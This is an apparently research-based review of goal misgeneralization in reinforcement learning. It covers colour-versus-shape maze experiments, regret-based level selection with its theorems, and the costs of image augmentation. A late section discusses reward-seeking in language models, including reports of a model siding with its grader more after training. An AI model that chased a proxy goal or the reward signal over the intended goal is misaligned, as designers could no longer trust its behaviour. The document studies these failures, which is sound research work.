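Image augmentation clearly can separate the goal from its proxy when one is a colour and the other is a shape, because both are matters of appearance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in Procgen mazes to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place. When they then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the line blocked the way to the gem. jbkjr and Langosco describe an earlier version in which an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem.

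The line could be anywhere in the maze during training, so no position could serve as a proxy. But the training levels never separated "yellow" from "line". Whether choosing the gem is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, and Langosco's team call it goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in this test when they tried to reproduce it in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Objects that remained visible were only one to four coloured pixels. In many trials, the agent therefore went to the only object it could detect rather than choosing colour over shape.

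### The green channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a cleaner version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, pure colours and objects that stay visible. Training an agent took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. Within each experiment, the agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Trained agents reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random moves. An agent heading for one object accidentally steps on the other about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

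The original result was replicated, as most of the 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went to the line, while others still chose the gem. If these agents had simply preferred colour to shape, the green line should have been no more attractive than the red one.

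The explanation lies in how the network receives colour. An image arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue:

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

An agent can find the training line through the red grid, the green grid or both. In a maze with a black background, an agent that uses only the green grid can't detect a red line, because the line and the background both have the value 0 in that grid. It therefore goes to the yellow gem, and an observer would conclude that it prefers colour to shape. If the line is green instead, the line and the gem stand out equally in the green grid. If the agent then picks the line, the observer would conclude that it prefers shape to colour.

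If this is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and found that one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other, less than they had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so perhaps it had also learned something about shape. Agents trained on a red line against black could detect it only through the red grid, and the researchers expected no misgeneralization. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents split about evenly, a result that has no explanation so far.

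The choice of grid was arbitrary and could change with the seed. Agents also differed in rarer ways. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A single trained agent, like the one behind the 89% figure, is therefore weak evidence of what a training method generally produces.

Neither study used augmentation, but the channel explanation suggests which kinds would help. A filter that mixes the three color channels would stop an agent from relying on green alone, while jitter that only changes a value from 255 to 230 would still let it do so.

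### When shape wins

In a much broader test, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that agents in mazes usually favoured shape over colour. Brown and Young used PPO to train 298 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal, and others on one goal and then another. Some runs also included a second object that gave no reward. They tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

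Each agent's choices were fairly consistent, even though nothing in training required it. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a chess-style rating for each agent. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the ratings correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

To predict preferences from training alone, they fitted a model in which features have different strengths and training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another. The strength was 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for a diamond and 1.6 for black, which was also the colour of the walls. If an agent starts out neutral and trains on a goal g, the model gives another object x the value

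v(x) / v(g) = k(x, g) / k(g, g),

where k adds up the fitted similarities between the features of the two objects. After training on a red cross, this comes to 63% of the goal's value for a blue cross and 29% for a red diamond, so shape dominates. After training on a red diamond, a blue diamond and a red cross both come to about 42%. The actual agent trained on a red diamond followed colour more than shape. "Shape beats colour" is thus an average over goals with plenty of exceptions.

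Langosco's agent chose colour instead, but the two studies used very different images, and their networks also differed. Brown and Young drew each object in a cell of 16 by 16 pixels, where a cross is easy to tell from a ring. In Langosco's images, the line shrank to a few pixels and hardly had a shape. Agents seem unlikely to have any general preference for colour or shape that a designer could count on.

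Agents also kept valuing the features of earlier goals, so one trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent relied on it more heavily and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained on red crosses from the start.

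The persistence fits the argument about optima. When the second stage contained only a red cross, a leftover preference for blue did not lower the agent's reward, so training had no pressure to remove it. The persistence also suggests that jitter introduced late may work differently from jitter used throughout, though nobody has tested this here. Brown and Young used one network design, one algorithm and one seed per agent. Averaging over many training histories partly makes up for the single seeds, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason for caution about the preferences of any individual agent in the study.

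### The designer has to know that colour is irrelevant

Suppose two designers train agents on the same yellow line. One wants the agent to collect lines, and the other wants it to collect yellow things. The rewards are identical in every training level. Color jitter gives the first designer the intended agent but makes the second designer's goal impossible to learn. It therefore separates the goal from its proxy only when the designer already knows that color is not part of the goal.

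The second designer has a harder task because image augmentation can easily train an agent to ignore colour, but no simple filter scrambles shape and keeps colour. The designer would have to find the line in each frame and redraw it as a gem or a star, which is close to editing the game.

*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) includes a case where the assumption is wrong. Its agents learned a version of the same jumping game by imitating optimal play on 18 tasks. In one arrangement of the training tasks, agents trained with random convolutions solved 50.7% of unseen tasks, compared with 17.8% for standard regularization. But when agents had to jump over red obstacles and run into green ones, random convolutions made them worse at unseen tasks with red obstacles. Only one obstacle was in view, so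 the agent had no second one to compare it with and couldn't tell which kind it faced.

Agarwal and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need the designer's knowledge. It treats two situations as similar if the best actions are similar, both immediately and later on, and trains the network to represent them similarly. It did better than random convolutions on the coloured obstacles, because the best actions there depend on colour. But it can't separate a goal from a proxy. In CoinRun levels with a fixed coin, "run right" and "get the coin" lead to the same actions everywhere, so the measure of similarity is the same for both. An algorithm that infers which features matter from optimal behaviour in training can't resolve an ambiguity that the training levels leave open.

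The same uncertainty arises with real objects. *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere* (2024) describes a robot agent that coped with new tables, new backgrounds and colourful distractors, but failed when the target object changed colour. This would be a visual shortcut if the robot was meant to pick up any cube, but the desired behaviour if it was meant to pick up only the red one. Tachet des Combes and his co-authors describe their success with shifted screens as "effectively trading supervision for generalization", and that description also applies to colour jitter.

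### No direct test

The obvious experiment is to train agents under standard augmentations with the coin or cheese in a fixed place, then move the object. Literature searches found no such experiment, but they covered papers from 2024 onward less well, so a recent one may exist. The central claim, that ordinary image augmentation doesn't remove a positional or directional proxy, is therefore based on the argument about optima and on indirect evidence.

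Several studies have either tested image augmentation or moved the goal, but not both. *Network Randomization* tested augmentations in CoinRun without moving the coin, while Armstrong and colleagues moved the coin but tested a different remedy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the fixed-cheese test in 2025 with the cheese in the top-left corner. One of their methods edits levels to put the cheese in a random place with probability α and in the corner otherwise, which varies the task rather than its appearance.

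Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let fixed-coin PPO agents in CoinRun ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking improved their results, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had already gone wrong. Further analysis suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all. If so, DrAC's penalties would do little to make the network represent it, since the network can satisfy them without detecting coins.

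Other evidence is less clear. When jbkjr and Langosco examined a CoinRun network on levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the network's value estimate. Several features responded to coins, but some also responded to saws or coloured ground. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment on their write-up that the network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the test used the Procgen version, which looks slightly different. Part of the effect could therefore come from the change in appearance rather than the coin's new position.

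A proper test would train agents with no augmentation, crops, strong colour jitter or random convolutions, using many seeds for each condition and always placing the coin at the far right. It would count how often each group misses a moved coin but still reaches the end, compared with an agent that can't detect coins. If the augmented agents ran past the coin as often as the unaugmented ones, the argument would have the empirical support it lacks. If they collected it more often, "run right" would still be an optimum, but augmentation would have made agents less likely to learn that policy. Designers without access to the level generator would then have a reason to use augmentation.

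## How much structural variation is enough?

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to run past it. This suggests that mixing a small random share of unusual levels into ordinary reinforcement learning could be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that random sampling trains the agent almost entirely on levels it has already mastered, so the training algorithm should seek out levels where pursuing a wrong goal loses reward. They support this with two theorems and experiments in three mazes. Seeking out levels clearly helped when the useful ones were rare. In one maze, though, random sampling beat the more flexible of their two methods, because that method misidentified which levels were worth training on.

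### Distinguishing levels, defined

Let R be the true goal and R̃ the proxy goal, and let V^R(π; θ) be the return that policy π can expect in level θ under R. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

arg max_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ arg max_π V^R(π; θ).

It is "C-distinguishing" if at least one policy π that is optimal for the proxy misses the best true return by more than C:

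V^R(π; θ) < max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − C.

The definition requires only "at least one" such policy. Suppose walls seal off the corner of a maze and the cheese lies elsewhere. No policy can reach the corner, so all policies do equally well at "go to the corner", including those that avoid the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, although a particular corner-seeking agent might still reach the cheese by chance and lose nothing.

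If C is 0, every level is either non-distinguishing or C-distinguishing. With a larger C, some levels are neither. For example, when C is 0.5, a level in which pursuing the proxy loses at most 0.1 belongs to neither class.

Moving from training to deployment then changes the probability of a distinguishing level from α to β, where 0 ≤ α < β ≤ 1. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1. In standard CoinRun, α = 0, and in a test with randomly placed coins, β is close to 1.

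### A small average loss

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average return over the training levels. Since training has to stop at some point, it finds a policy within some margin ε of the best average. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that meets three conditions at once:

- V^R(π; Λ_train) ≥ max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_train) − ε, so π is good enough for training to stop there.
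- V^R̃(π; Λ_deploy) = max_π′ V^R̃(π′; Λ_deploy), so π pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment.
- V^R(π; Λ_deploy) < max_π′ V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC, so π does badly at the true goal there.

Λ_train and Λ_deploy are the distributions of levels in training and deployment. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

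Suppose α = 0.01 and the best possible average return is 0.95. A policy that fails completely on the distinguishing 1% of levels still averages at least 0.94. Training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum can end with any policy that averages above 0.93, including this one. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and C = 0.5, the same policy loses more than 0.45 on average.

The theorem shows that such a policy can survive training, but not that training is likely to find it, because a policy that always heads for the cheese also scores above 0.93. Which policy an agent learns depends on the network and the algorithm, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave both out of the theory.

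Nor does the theorem guarantee success once α exceeds ε. If the proxy policy loses L on average in each distinguishing level, its overall loss in training is α · L, and it drops out of the acceptable set only when

α · L > ε.

With ε = 0.02 and L = 1, a share just above 2% is enough. If following the proxy causes only a short detour, so that L = 0.05, the share has to exceed 40%. Even then, a policy that pursues the proxy in only some of the distinguishing levels may still be acceptable. No single percentage is enough in general, because the answer depends on how much a mistake reduces performance and how thoroughly the agent trains.

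### Minimizing the worst regret

An average dilutes a rare failure, but a maximum does not. The alternative objective uses regret, the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return the agent gets:

G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ).

Training then minimizes regret on whichever distribution of levels is worst for the current policy:

min_π max_Λ G^R(π; Λ).

According to the second theorem, any policy within ε of the optimum on this objective is within ε of the best true return on every deployment distribution. In the formal model, the policy knows which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them and the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. This guarantee doesn't depend on α. With ε = 0.02, the policy loses at most 0.02 however often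 the cheese moves.

Conversely, a policy within ε of optimal on every possible distribution has a worst-case regret of at most ε, so any method that protects against all shifts must produce such a policy.

The guarantee requires more than it seems to, because the same ε is much harder to reach for the worst case than for the average. An agent can be within 0.02 of the best average while failing completely in one level out of fifty, but to be within 0.02 of the best worst case it must play almost perfectly in all of them. Much of the difficulty is in training an agent to that point, which the guarantee assumes can be done.

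If the algorithm that picks the levels falls short of the maximum regret by up to η, the bound loosens only to ε + η. Dropping the assumption of full information weakens the guarantee more. Suppose a corridor looks identical in two levels, with a coin worth 1 at the left end in one and at the right end in the other, and the agent has time to visit only one end. Every policy has a regret of at least 0.5 in one of these levels. The lowest achievable maximum regret is therefore 0.5, so a policy could also lose 0.5 in levels where nothing is hidden and still count as optimal. This could matter in games like CoinRun, whose moving view shows only part of the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a 2024 refinement of the minimax rule, by Beukman and colleagues, as a way around this problem.

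It might seem simpler to train on the levels with the lowest return. Invented numbers for three mazes show what goes wrong:

| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese moved away | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cheese walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's return is equally low whether the cheese has been moved or walled in, but the agent can learn only from mazes where it has been moved. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels by low return, unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the stored levels in most settings of the corner maze, compared with about 18% of the levels from the ordinary generator. The resulting agents did poorly even in ordinary mazes.

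### Ten per cent in two mazes, one in the third

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games on a 13-by-13 grid, with randomly placed walls and at most 128 steps per episode. The agent receives an exact map, with separate layers for the walls, the mouse and each kind of object. A failure therefore can't come from a blurred or missing object, as it could in the yellow-line experiment.

| Game | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed with random sampling |
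|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The share α ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% included for comparison. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests, and were tested on levels from the distinguishing generator. Plain domain randomization drew fresh levels at random from the mixture for every update.

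At shares below those in the last column, agents did well in ordinary levels but badly in the test, where they still reached the corner or the dish. In Keys and Chests, the number of keys they carried indicated a wrong goal. These agents had kept their skills but were pursuing a proxy.

In Cheese on a Dish, with a share of 0.1%, agents gradually stopped making the mistake when training continued beyond 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, since longer training should shrink ε. But at lower shares, plain randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

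### Keeping the levels the agent fails

The regret-based methods change how often the agent trains on each level. The simpler one is a version of prioritized level replay, or PLR. It maintains a store of 4,096 levels and alternates between two kinds of cycle:

1. In about two cycles out of three, it draws new levels from the training mixture, lets the agent play them without learning, and estimates the regret in each. Levels with high estimates go into the store and push out levels with low ones.
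2. In the remaining cycles, it draws levels from the store, favouring those with high regret, trains the agent on them and updates the estimates.

If 0.1% of levels are distinguishing, only about one in four batches of 256 new levels contains one. Plain randomization trains on that level and discards it, while PLR can keep it and return to it until the agent has learned to find the cheese. The level's regret then falls, and other levels replace it.

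ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) adds a third step. After each training cycle, it copies the levels it has just used, makes twelve small changes to each copy, and stores the copies with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, these changes could add or remove a wall or move the mouse, but could not move the cheese out of the corner, so ACCEL could turn one distinguishing level into many similar ones but could not create the first one.

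Both regret-based methods trained on distinguishing levels more often than those levels occurred in the mixture, with one exception in Keys and Chests. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based variant worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the mixture, where plain randomization failed, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret values did best, working in all three games at every nonzero share, down to one level in 100,000. All methods learned from the same number of steps, but the regret-based ones also played extra episodes to score levels.

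When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, these methods failed along with plain randomization. PLR can't store a level that never arises. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed ACCEL to place the cheese at random as part of an edit, and it avoided the wrong goal even with the same starting mixture. That is a real success for the algorithm, but someone had to include moving the cheese among the permitted edits, and a designer who thinks of that edit could also have randomized the cheese's position from the start.

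In another variation, the cheese in the distinguishing levels was restricted to a region near the corner. Plain randomization did badly for every region size, consistent with the earlier Maze experiment. Agents trained with the regret-based methods sometimes learned to find cheese anywhere, so frequent training on levels with cheese near the corner can partly make up for a lack of more varied levels.

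The researchers tested one trained agent per setting with the cheese in 122 different cells of the same maze. Agents trained with the stronger methods did well on more of these positions, but still failed on some. A policy that minimized worst-case regret would not have high regret at any position.

### When good levels look useless

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in a level. For the mazes with cheese, a program can calculate that return from the shortest path. For Keys and Chests, the program had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting things. No such program exists for most tasks worth automating, so a practical method has to estimate regret. In these experiments, the estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in a level minus its current average return there.

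This estimate can be badly wrong about a level the agent has never played well. Suppose a maze has ten keys and three chests, each chest is worth 1, and discounting is negligible. An agent that pursues keys has never opened more than one chest there and still opens one on average. Its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, but its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. In an ordinary maze, the same agent once opened three chests and now averages two, so its estimated regret is 1 and the algorithm will prioritize that maze.

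Something like this apparently happened. Chests are much scarcer in the distinguishing levels of this game, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return there by luck. With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than both plain randomization and PLR. Copying levels probably made this worse by filling the store with variants of the wrong ones. The problem disappeared with exact regret.

This weakens the case for seeking levels out but doesn't refute it. Random sampling has the advantage that errors in estimating regret don't affect it. If 10% of the levels in the mixture are distinguishing, about 10% of training will be on those levels.

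### Why the thresholds differ

The 2% from CoinRun and the 10% from two of the mazes don't measure quite the same thing, so they may not contradict each other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as sufficient to prevent the wrong goal, but in the original experiment larger shares still brought some improvement. That experiment also tested nothing between 0 and 2%, so CoinRun agents could begin to improve below 2%.

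The number of distinguishing levels doesn't explain the difference. If each of the 256 parallel copies of the maze received one new level per update cycle, an agent went through about 1.56 million levels in 200 million steps. At a share of 1%, about 15,600 of these were distinguishing levels, which was too few in Cheese in the Corner. The CoinRun agents may have had only about 2,000 distinguishing levels, though they would have replayed each one many times.

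The penalty for a mistake explains more. In the two games with low thresholds, an agent loses everything if it goes to the wrong place and touches the dish, which ends the episode, or if it runs past the coin. Gathering surplus keys mostly causes delay, which reduces the return only slightly under the same mild discounting as in the original Maze, unless time runs out. By the formula α · L > ε, such a mild penalty requires a much larger share.

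Cheese in the Corner fits this account less well. Reaching the corner doesn't end the episode, so an agent could go there first and then turn to the cheese without losing much reward. But the agents that failed got low returns, so they evidently didn't turn back often enough, and each mistake lost them a lot of reward. Perhaps the ease of learning the proxy mattered more there. The rule "go up and to the left" works from anywhere in the maze and requires no attention to the cheese, whereas an agent that heads for the dish must already locate an object. But "go right" is just as simple, and in CoinRun 2% made a large difference. The games also differ in their images, layouts and training details, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

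There is direct evidence that the prominence of the wrong goal matters. In the main version of Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used six identical layers of the map to show the dish and only one to show the cheese, so that the dish would be more prominent. With one layer for each, even plain randomization was fairly robust when only a small share of levels were distinguishing, and it became more vulnerable as they added dish layers. The levels and rewards stayed the same. The regret-based methods picked out distinguishing levels at about the same rate in every version, and their results changed much less.

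This result connects the two remedies, because changing the input can alter how many distinguishing levels the agent needs. An augmentation that made the dish harder to rely on might lower the threshold in the same way, if the designer knew the dish was the wrong target.

Brown and Young found similar differences in salience between colours and shapes. They also found that an established feature can block the learning of a new one, which they relate to "gradient starvation", where a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others. An agent that already gets nearly all the reward by heading for the corner has little more to gain by learning about cheese. Early goals also tend to persist, so levels that separate the cheese from the corner may need to make up a larger share of the mixture if they are added late in training than if they are included from the start. The maze experiments kept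 the mixture constant, so they don't test this.

### Levels someone can build and score

A designer who knows that the cheese might move doesn't need a threshold and can move it in a large share of levels, though not necessarily all. In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on levels with plentiful keys did worse when keys were scarce, so the training mixture still has to include the original kind of level.

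Thresholds matter when nobody knows the proxy. A broad level generator may accidentally produce levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, but nobody has measured how often. If the rate is 10%, random sampling will probably be enough, while at one in 10,000, selection by regret offers a better chance of finding them. Its advantage over the simple recipe is that nobody has to name the proxy or label the levels.

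Training to minimize regret still requires a generator that can produce levels where the intended goal and the wrong goal call for different behavior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that simulators and learned world models can supply a very wide range of situations. This is plausible for mazes but more doubtful for things like the reactions of other people. If no level available before deployment distinguishes the two goals, the theorem about regret still holds but gives no protection, because it doesn't cover the levels the agent meets in deployment. One alternative is an agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

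The reward must also be correct in unusual levels, where designers have had the least opportunity to check it. A faulty reward does more damage when the algorithm selects levels by regret, because the process that repeats rare levels that teach the agent about cheese would also repeat rare levels with scoring errors. Suppose a bug gives 100 points for standing in a particular doorway in one maze out of 10,000. Random sampling would rarely select that maze. But once an agent finds the bug by chance, the best return on record for that maze is 100, so its estimated regret is very high and the regret-based algorithm will train on it repeatedly.

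### Variety and the pursuit of reward

More diverse training may also make language models more likely to develop reward-seeking, in which a model works out what earns reward and does that. *Physics of RL* proposes this hypothesis and applies a toy model to reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make such traits more or less common during reinforcement learning.

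If a million training episodes are split evenly across 10 environments, each environment gets 100,000 episodes, enough for the model to learn habits that work only there. With 1,000 environments, each gets only 1,000. A general strategy can gain from all million episodes in both cases, provided that what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still dominate after training if the environments are diverse enough.

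The evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of a model from one training run sided with their grader more than earlier versions did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model trained on tasks with checkable answers, and found no such shift. The replication covered only one model, and it compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning, not training runs with more and less variety.

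If the hypothesis is right, the remedy for narrow proxies can't rule out the proxy goal "get whatever the training signal rewards", however many levels are added. As long as the reward is correct, a policy that maximizes the signal also maximizes the true goal, so every training level is non-distinguishing for this proxy. Selecting levels by regret doesn't help, because regret is calculated from the same signal. The two goals call for different behaviour only in levels where the signal is wrong, and there the reward favours the proxy.

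## What each approach can damage and what it costs

A designer who doesn't know the proxy has to guess what to vary, and some guesses will be wrong. Randomizing a structural feature that never mattered mostly wastes training time, but altering a visual feature that did matter can remove information the agent needs.

### Where colour or position carries meaning

In the Procgen game Plunder, the player has to fire at enemy ships and spare friendly ones, telling them apart by colour, so an agent that has learned to ignore colour can't play well. *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ko and Ok, 2022) sorts 11 of the 16 Procgen games by the kind of augmentation likely to do harm. Its version of cropping keeps a random rectangle of the frame and blacks out the rest, so it can hide the player's character.

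| Games | Augmentation to avoid | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Ninja, Climber, FruitBot, Jumper | Crops | The view is centred on the character, which a crop can hide |
| BigFish, Chaser, Dodgeball, Plunder | Colour changes | The colour of objects has a meaning |
| Heist, Maze | Neither | |

The grouping fits the results of Raileanu and colleagues well. In ten of these games, the augmentation that worked best in their experiments is one that Ko and Ok would allow. The exception is FruitBot, where cropping worked best. This isn't an independent check, since Ko and Ok built on the earlier paper.

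Network randomization, which passes frames through random filters, had a mean test return on Procgen that was only 78.0% of PPO's. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reprints the scores for individual games, which show that the losses were concentrated in the four games where Ko and Ok avoid colour changes. Network randomization averaged about a third of PPO's score in those four (with the Dodgeball misprint corrected) and 104% in the other seven.

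Meaningful colours can't be the whole explanation, because network randomization also generalized poorly in StarPilot, which is outside the grouping. It scored 26.3 on training levels, close to PPO's 29.8, but only 8.8 on new levels, where PPO scored 24.7. The reason is unclear. The method also helped little in Ko and Ok's CoinRun experiment, where agents trained on 200 levels with a single background and then faced new backgrounds. PPO scored 5.48 out of 10, network randomization 5.65, and DrAC with random filters 7.54. The large gains that *Network Randomization* reported for this game may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

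The choice of augmentation can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In Ko and Ok's BigFish runs, PPO scored a little over 7 on new levels. DrAC scored 13.63 with crops and 0.91 with randomly coloured boxes pasted over the frame.

Raileanu and colleagues tested a version of DrAC that picked one of eight augmentations at random before each update. Its mean test return was 103.4% of PPO's, compared with 132.7% for crops in every game and 138.1% for the best augmentation in each. A designer who doesn't know which features matter would therefore gain almost nothing by augmenting at random. Always cropping captures most of the benefit on Procgen, but that was learned by testing on Procgen and may not hold elsewhere. Raileanu and colleagues point out that intuition is a poor substitute for testing. Ninja looks much like Jumper, but colour jitter worked best in one and random convolutions in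 the other.

Sometimes none of the augmentations helps. In BossFight, the best one was flipping the image, which confuses left and right in many games, and DrAC still scored 7.5, slightly below PPO's 7.7. Rotation is usually harmful, but it was the best augmentation in CaveFlyer. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the game already showing its scenery at many angles.

### New backgrounds or new levels

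Ko and Ok also measured generalization to new backgrounds separately from generalization to new levels, which ordinary Procgen scores combine. They trained agents on 200 levels with one background, then tested them on the same levels with new backgrounds and on new levels with the original background.

Their own method is a form of distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another. It stores a copy of the agent's policy, π_old, and trains the current policy π to match it on both the original image o and the altered image f(o):

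L = KL[π_old(a|o) | π(a|o)] + KL[π_old(a|o) | π(a|f(o))]

A similar pair of terms can be added for the value estimates. The first term keeps the agent's behaviour on normal images unchanged, and the second extends that behaviour to altered ones. DrAC's penalties include nothing like the first term. Ko and Ok note that a network could reduce those penalties to zero by responding identically to every image. This possibility is harmless only while the reward is also shaping the policy.

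Distillation can take place in separate rounds throughout training or once at the end. These are the mean scores relative to PPO, over seven games for random convolutions and six for crops, with five runs each:

| Augmentation | When applied | Training levels | New backgrounds | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | Throughout, with DrAC | 0.88 | 1.86 | 0.84 |
| Random convolution | Throughout, by distillation | 0.88 | 1.92 | 0.70 |
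| Random convolution | At the end, by distillation | 0.98 | 2.11 | 0.87 |
| Crop | Throughout, with DrAC | 1.08 | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Crop | Throughout, by distillation | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.80 |
| Crop | At the end, by distillation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

Random convolutions roughly doubled scores on new backgrounds but lowered them on new levels by 13% to 30%. Crops raised scores on new levels and lowered them on new backgrounds, though by a smaller amount. An augmentation can therefore make an agent more robust to one change and less robust to another, and a designer who tests only the change it was meant for will miss the loss. Ma and colleagues say that augmentation works well if the difference between training and test is known in advance, but when the proxy is unknown, the designer does not know this difference.

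### When to augment

The table suggests that timing matters. Ko and Ok tested this by applying crops during the first 5 million steps, the last 5 million or all 25 million. In Chaser, crops helped the agent learn, so using them throughout was best. If they stopped early, the agent's responses to cropped and normal images drifted apart again. In Heist, crops slightly hindered learning. The test score stopped improving soon after early crops ended, while late crops raised it quickly. In image classification, by contrast, a short early period of augmentation is enough. Ko and Ok attribute the difference to the shifting data and objective in reinforcement learning, which cause the network to forget.

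Heist can also show whether augmentation erases information or disrupts learning, because its coloured keys open locks of the same colour. DrAC with random convolutions reduced the training score from 9.0 to 5.95, the largest drop of the seven games. Most of this damage came from augmenting while the agent was still learning. Distillation with the same convolutions at the end of training kept the training score at 8.72 and raised the score on new backgrounds from 5.18 to 8.15. A key still matches its lock after a random convolution, and the agent could evidently cope with the new colours once it knew how to play.

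Late distillation is also faster. With random convolutions, PPO followed by distillation took about 7 hours on one graphics card, compared with 18 hours when distillation ran throughout training.

Ko and Ok avoided having to know the right timing by letting the algorithm choose an augmentation during training, with "none" as one of the options, and then distilling all of them at the end. The difference is largest when several augmentations are used. In Chaser, DrAC with crops and colour changes together scored 0.16 on training levels, compared with 5.63 for plain PPO and 7.23 for the automatic schedule. The automatic schedule also raised the score on new backgrounds from 0.87 to 3.18 and on new levels from 4.83 to 6.43. Ko and Ok also tried a plainly wrong augmentation, which replaced the image with solid black. DrAC's training score in Chaser fell to 1.49, while the automatic schedule, which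 could choose other options, reached 6.28.

Other methods protect learning by splitting it into parts. SODA trains the image encoder on strongly altered frames and the policy on mildly altered ones. SECANT first trains an expert with weak augmentation, then trains a second network to imitate it under strong augmentation. Ma and colleagues list scores for six movement tasks with videos in the background. The averages are 786 for SECANT, 713 for SODA and 499 for DrQ, which only shifts the image. Scores on some tasks vary widely between runs, so small differences mean little, but SECANT and SODA both score far above DrQ.

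Distillation does not correct a wrong goal, because the new network learns to imitate the original agent. If that agent runs past a coin that has been moved, the new one learns to do the same on any background. Augmentation throughout training has some chance of changing which goal the agent learns, for better or worse. Postponing augmentation removes most of its interference, but also most of that chance.

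### Damage that the training score hides

Blacking out the screen is an easy mistake to catch because the agent starts to lose. Automatic methods choose augmentations by training return, so they can reject one that makes the game unplayable.

Training return doesn't show when an augmentation removes information that only becomes important later. If an augmentation often covers the coin in CoinRun but leaves the end wall visible, the return stays high, because the coin is always at the end of the level and the agent can reach it without seeing it.

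The jumping game of Agarwal and colleagues, where an obstacle's colour determined whether to jump, falls between these cases. Measuring how much random convolutions had harmed performance required a test on new arrangements. A comparison with an unaugmented agent on levels where the suspected features do not occur together would catch more of these problems than the training score does. But someone would have to build those levels, and augmentation was supposed to avoid that work.

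### The price of structural variety

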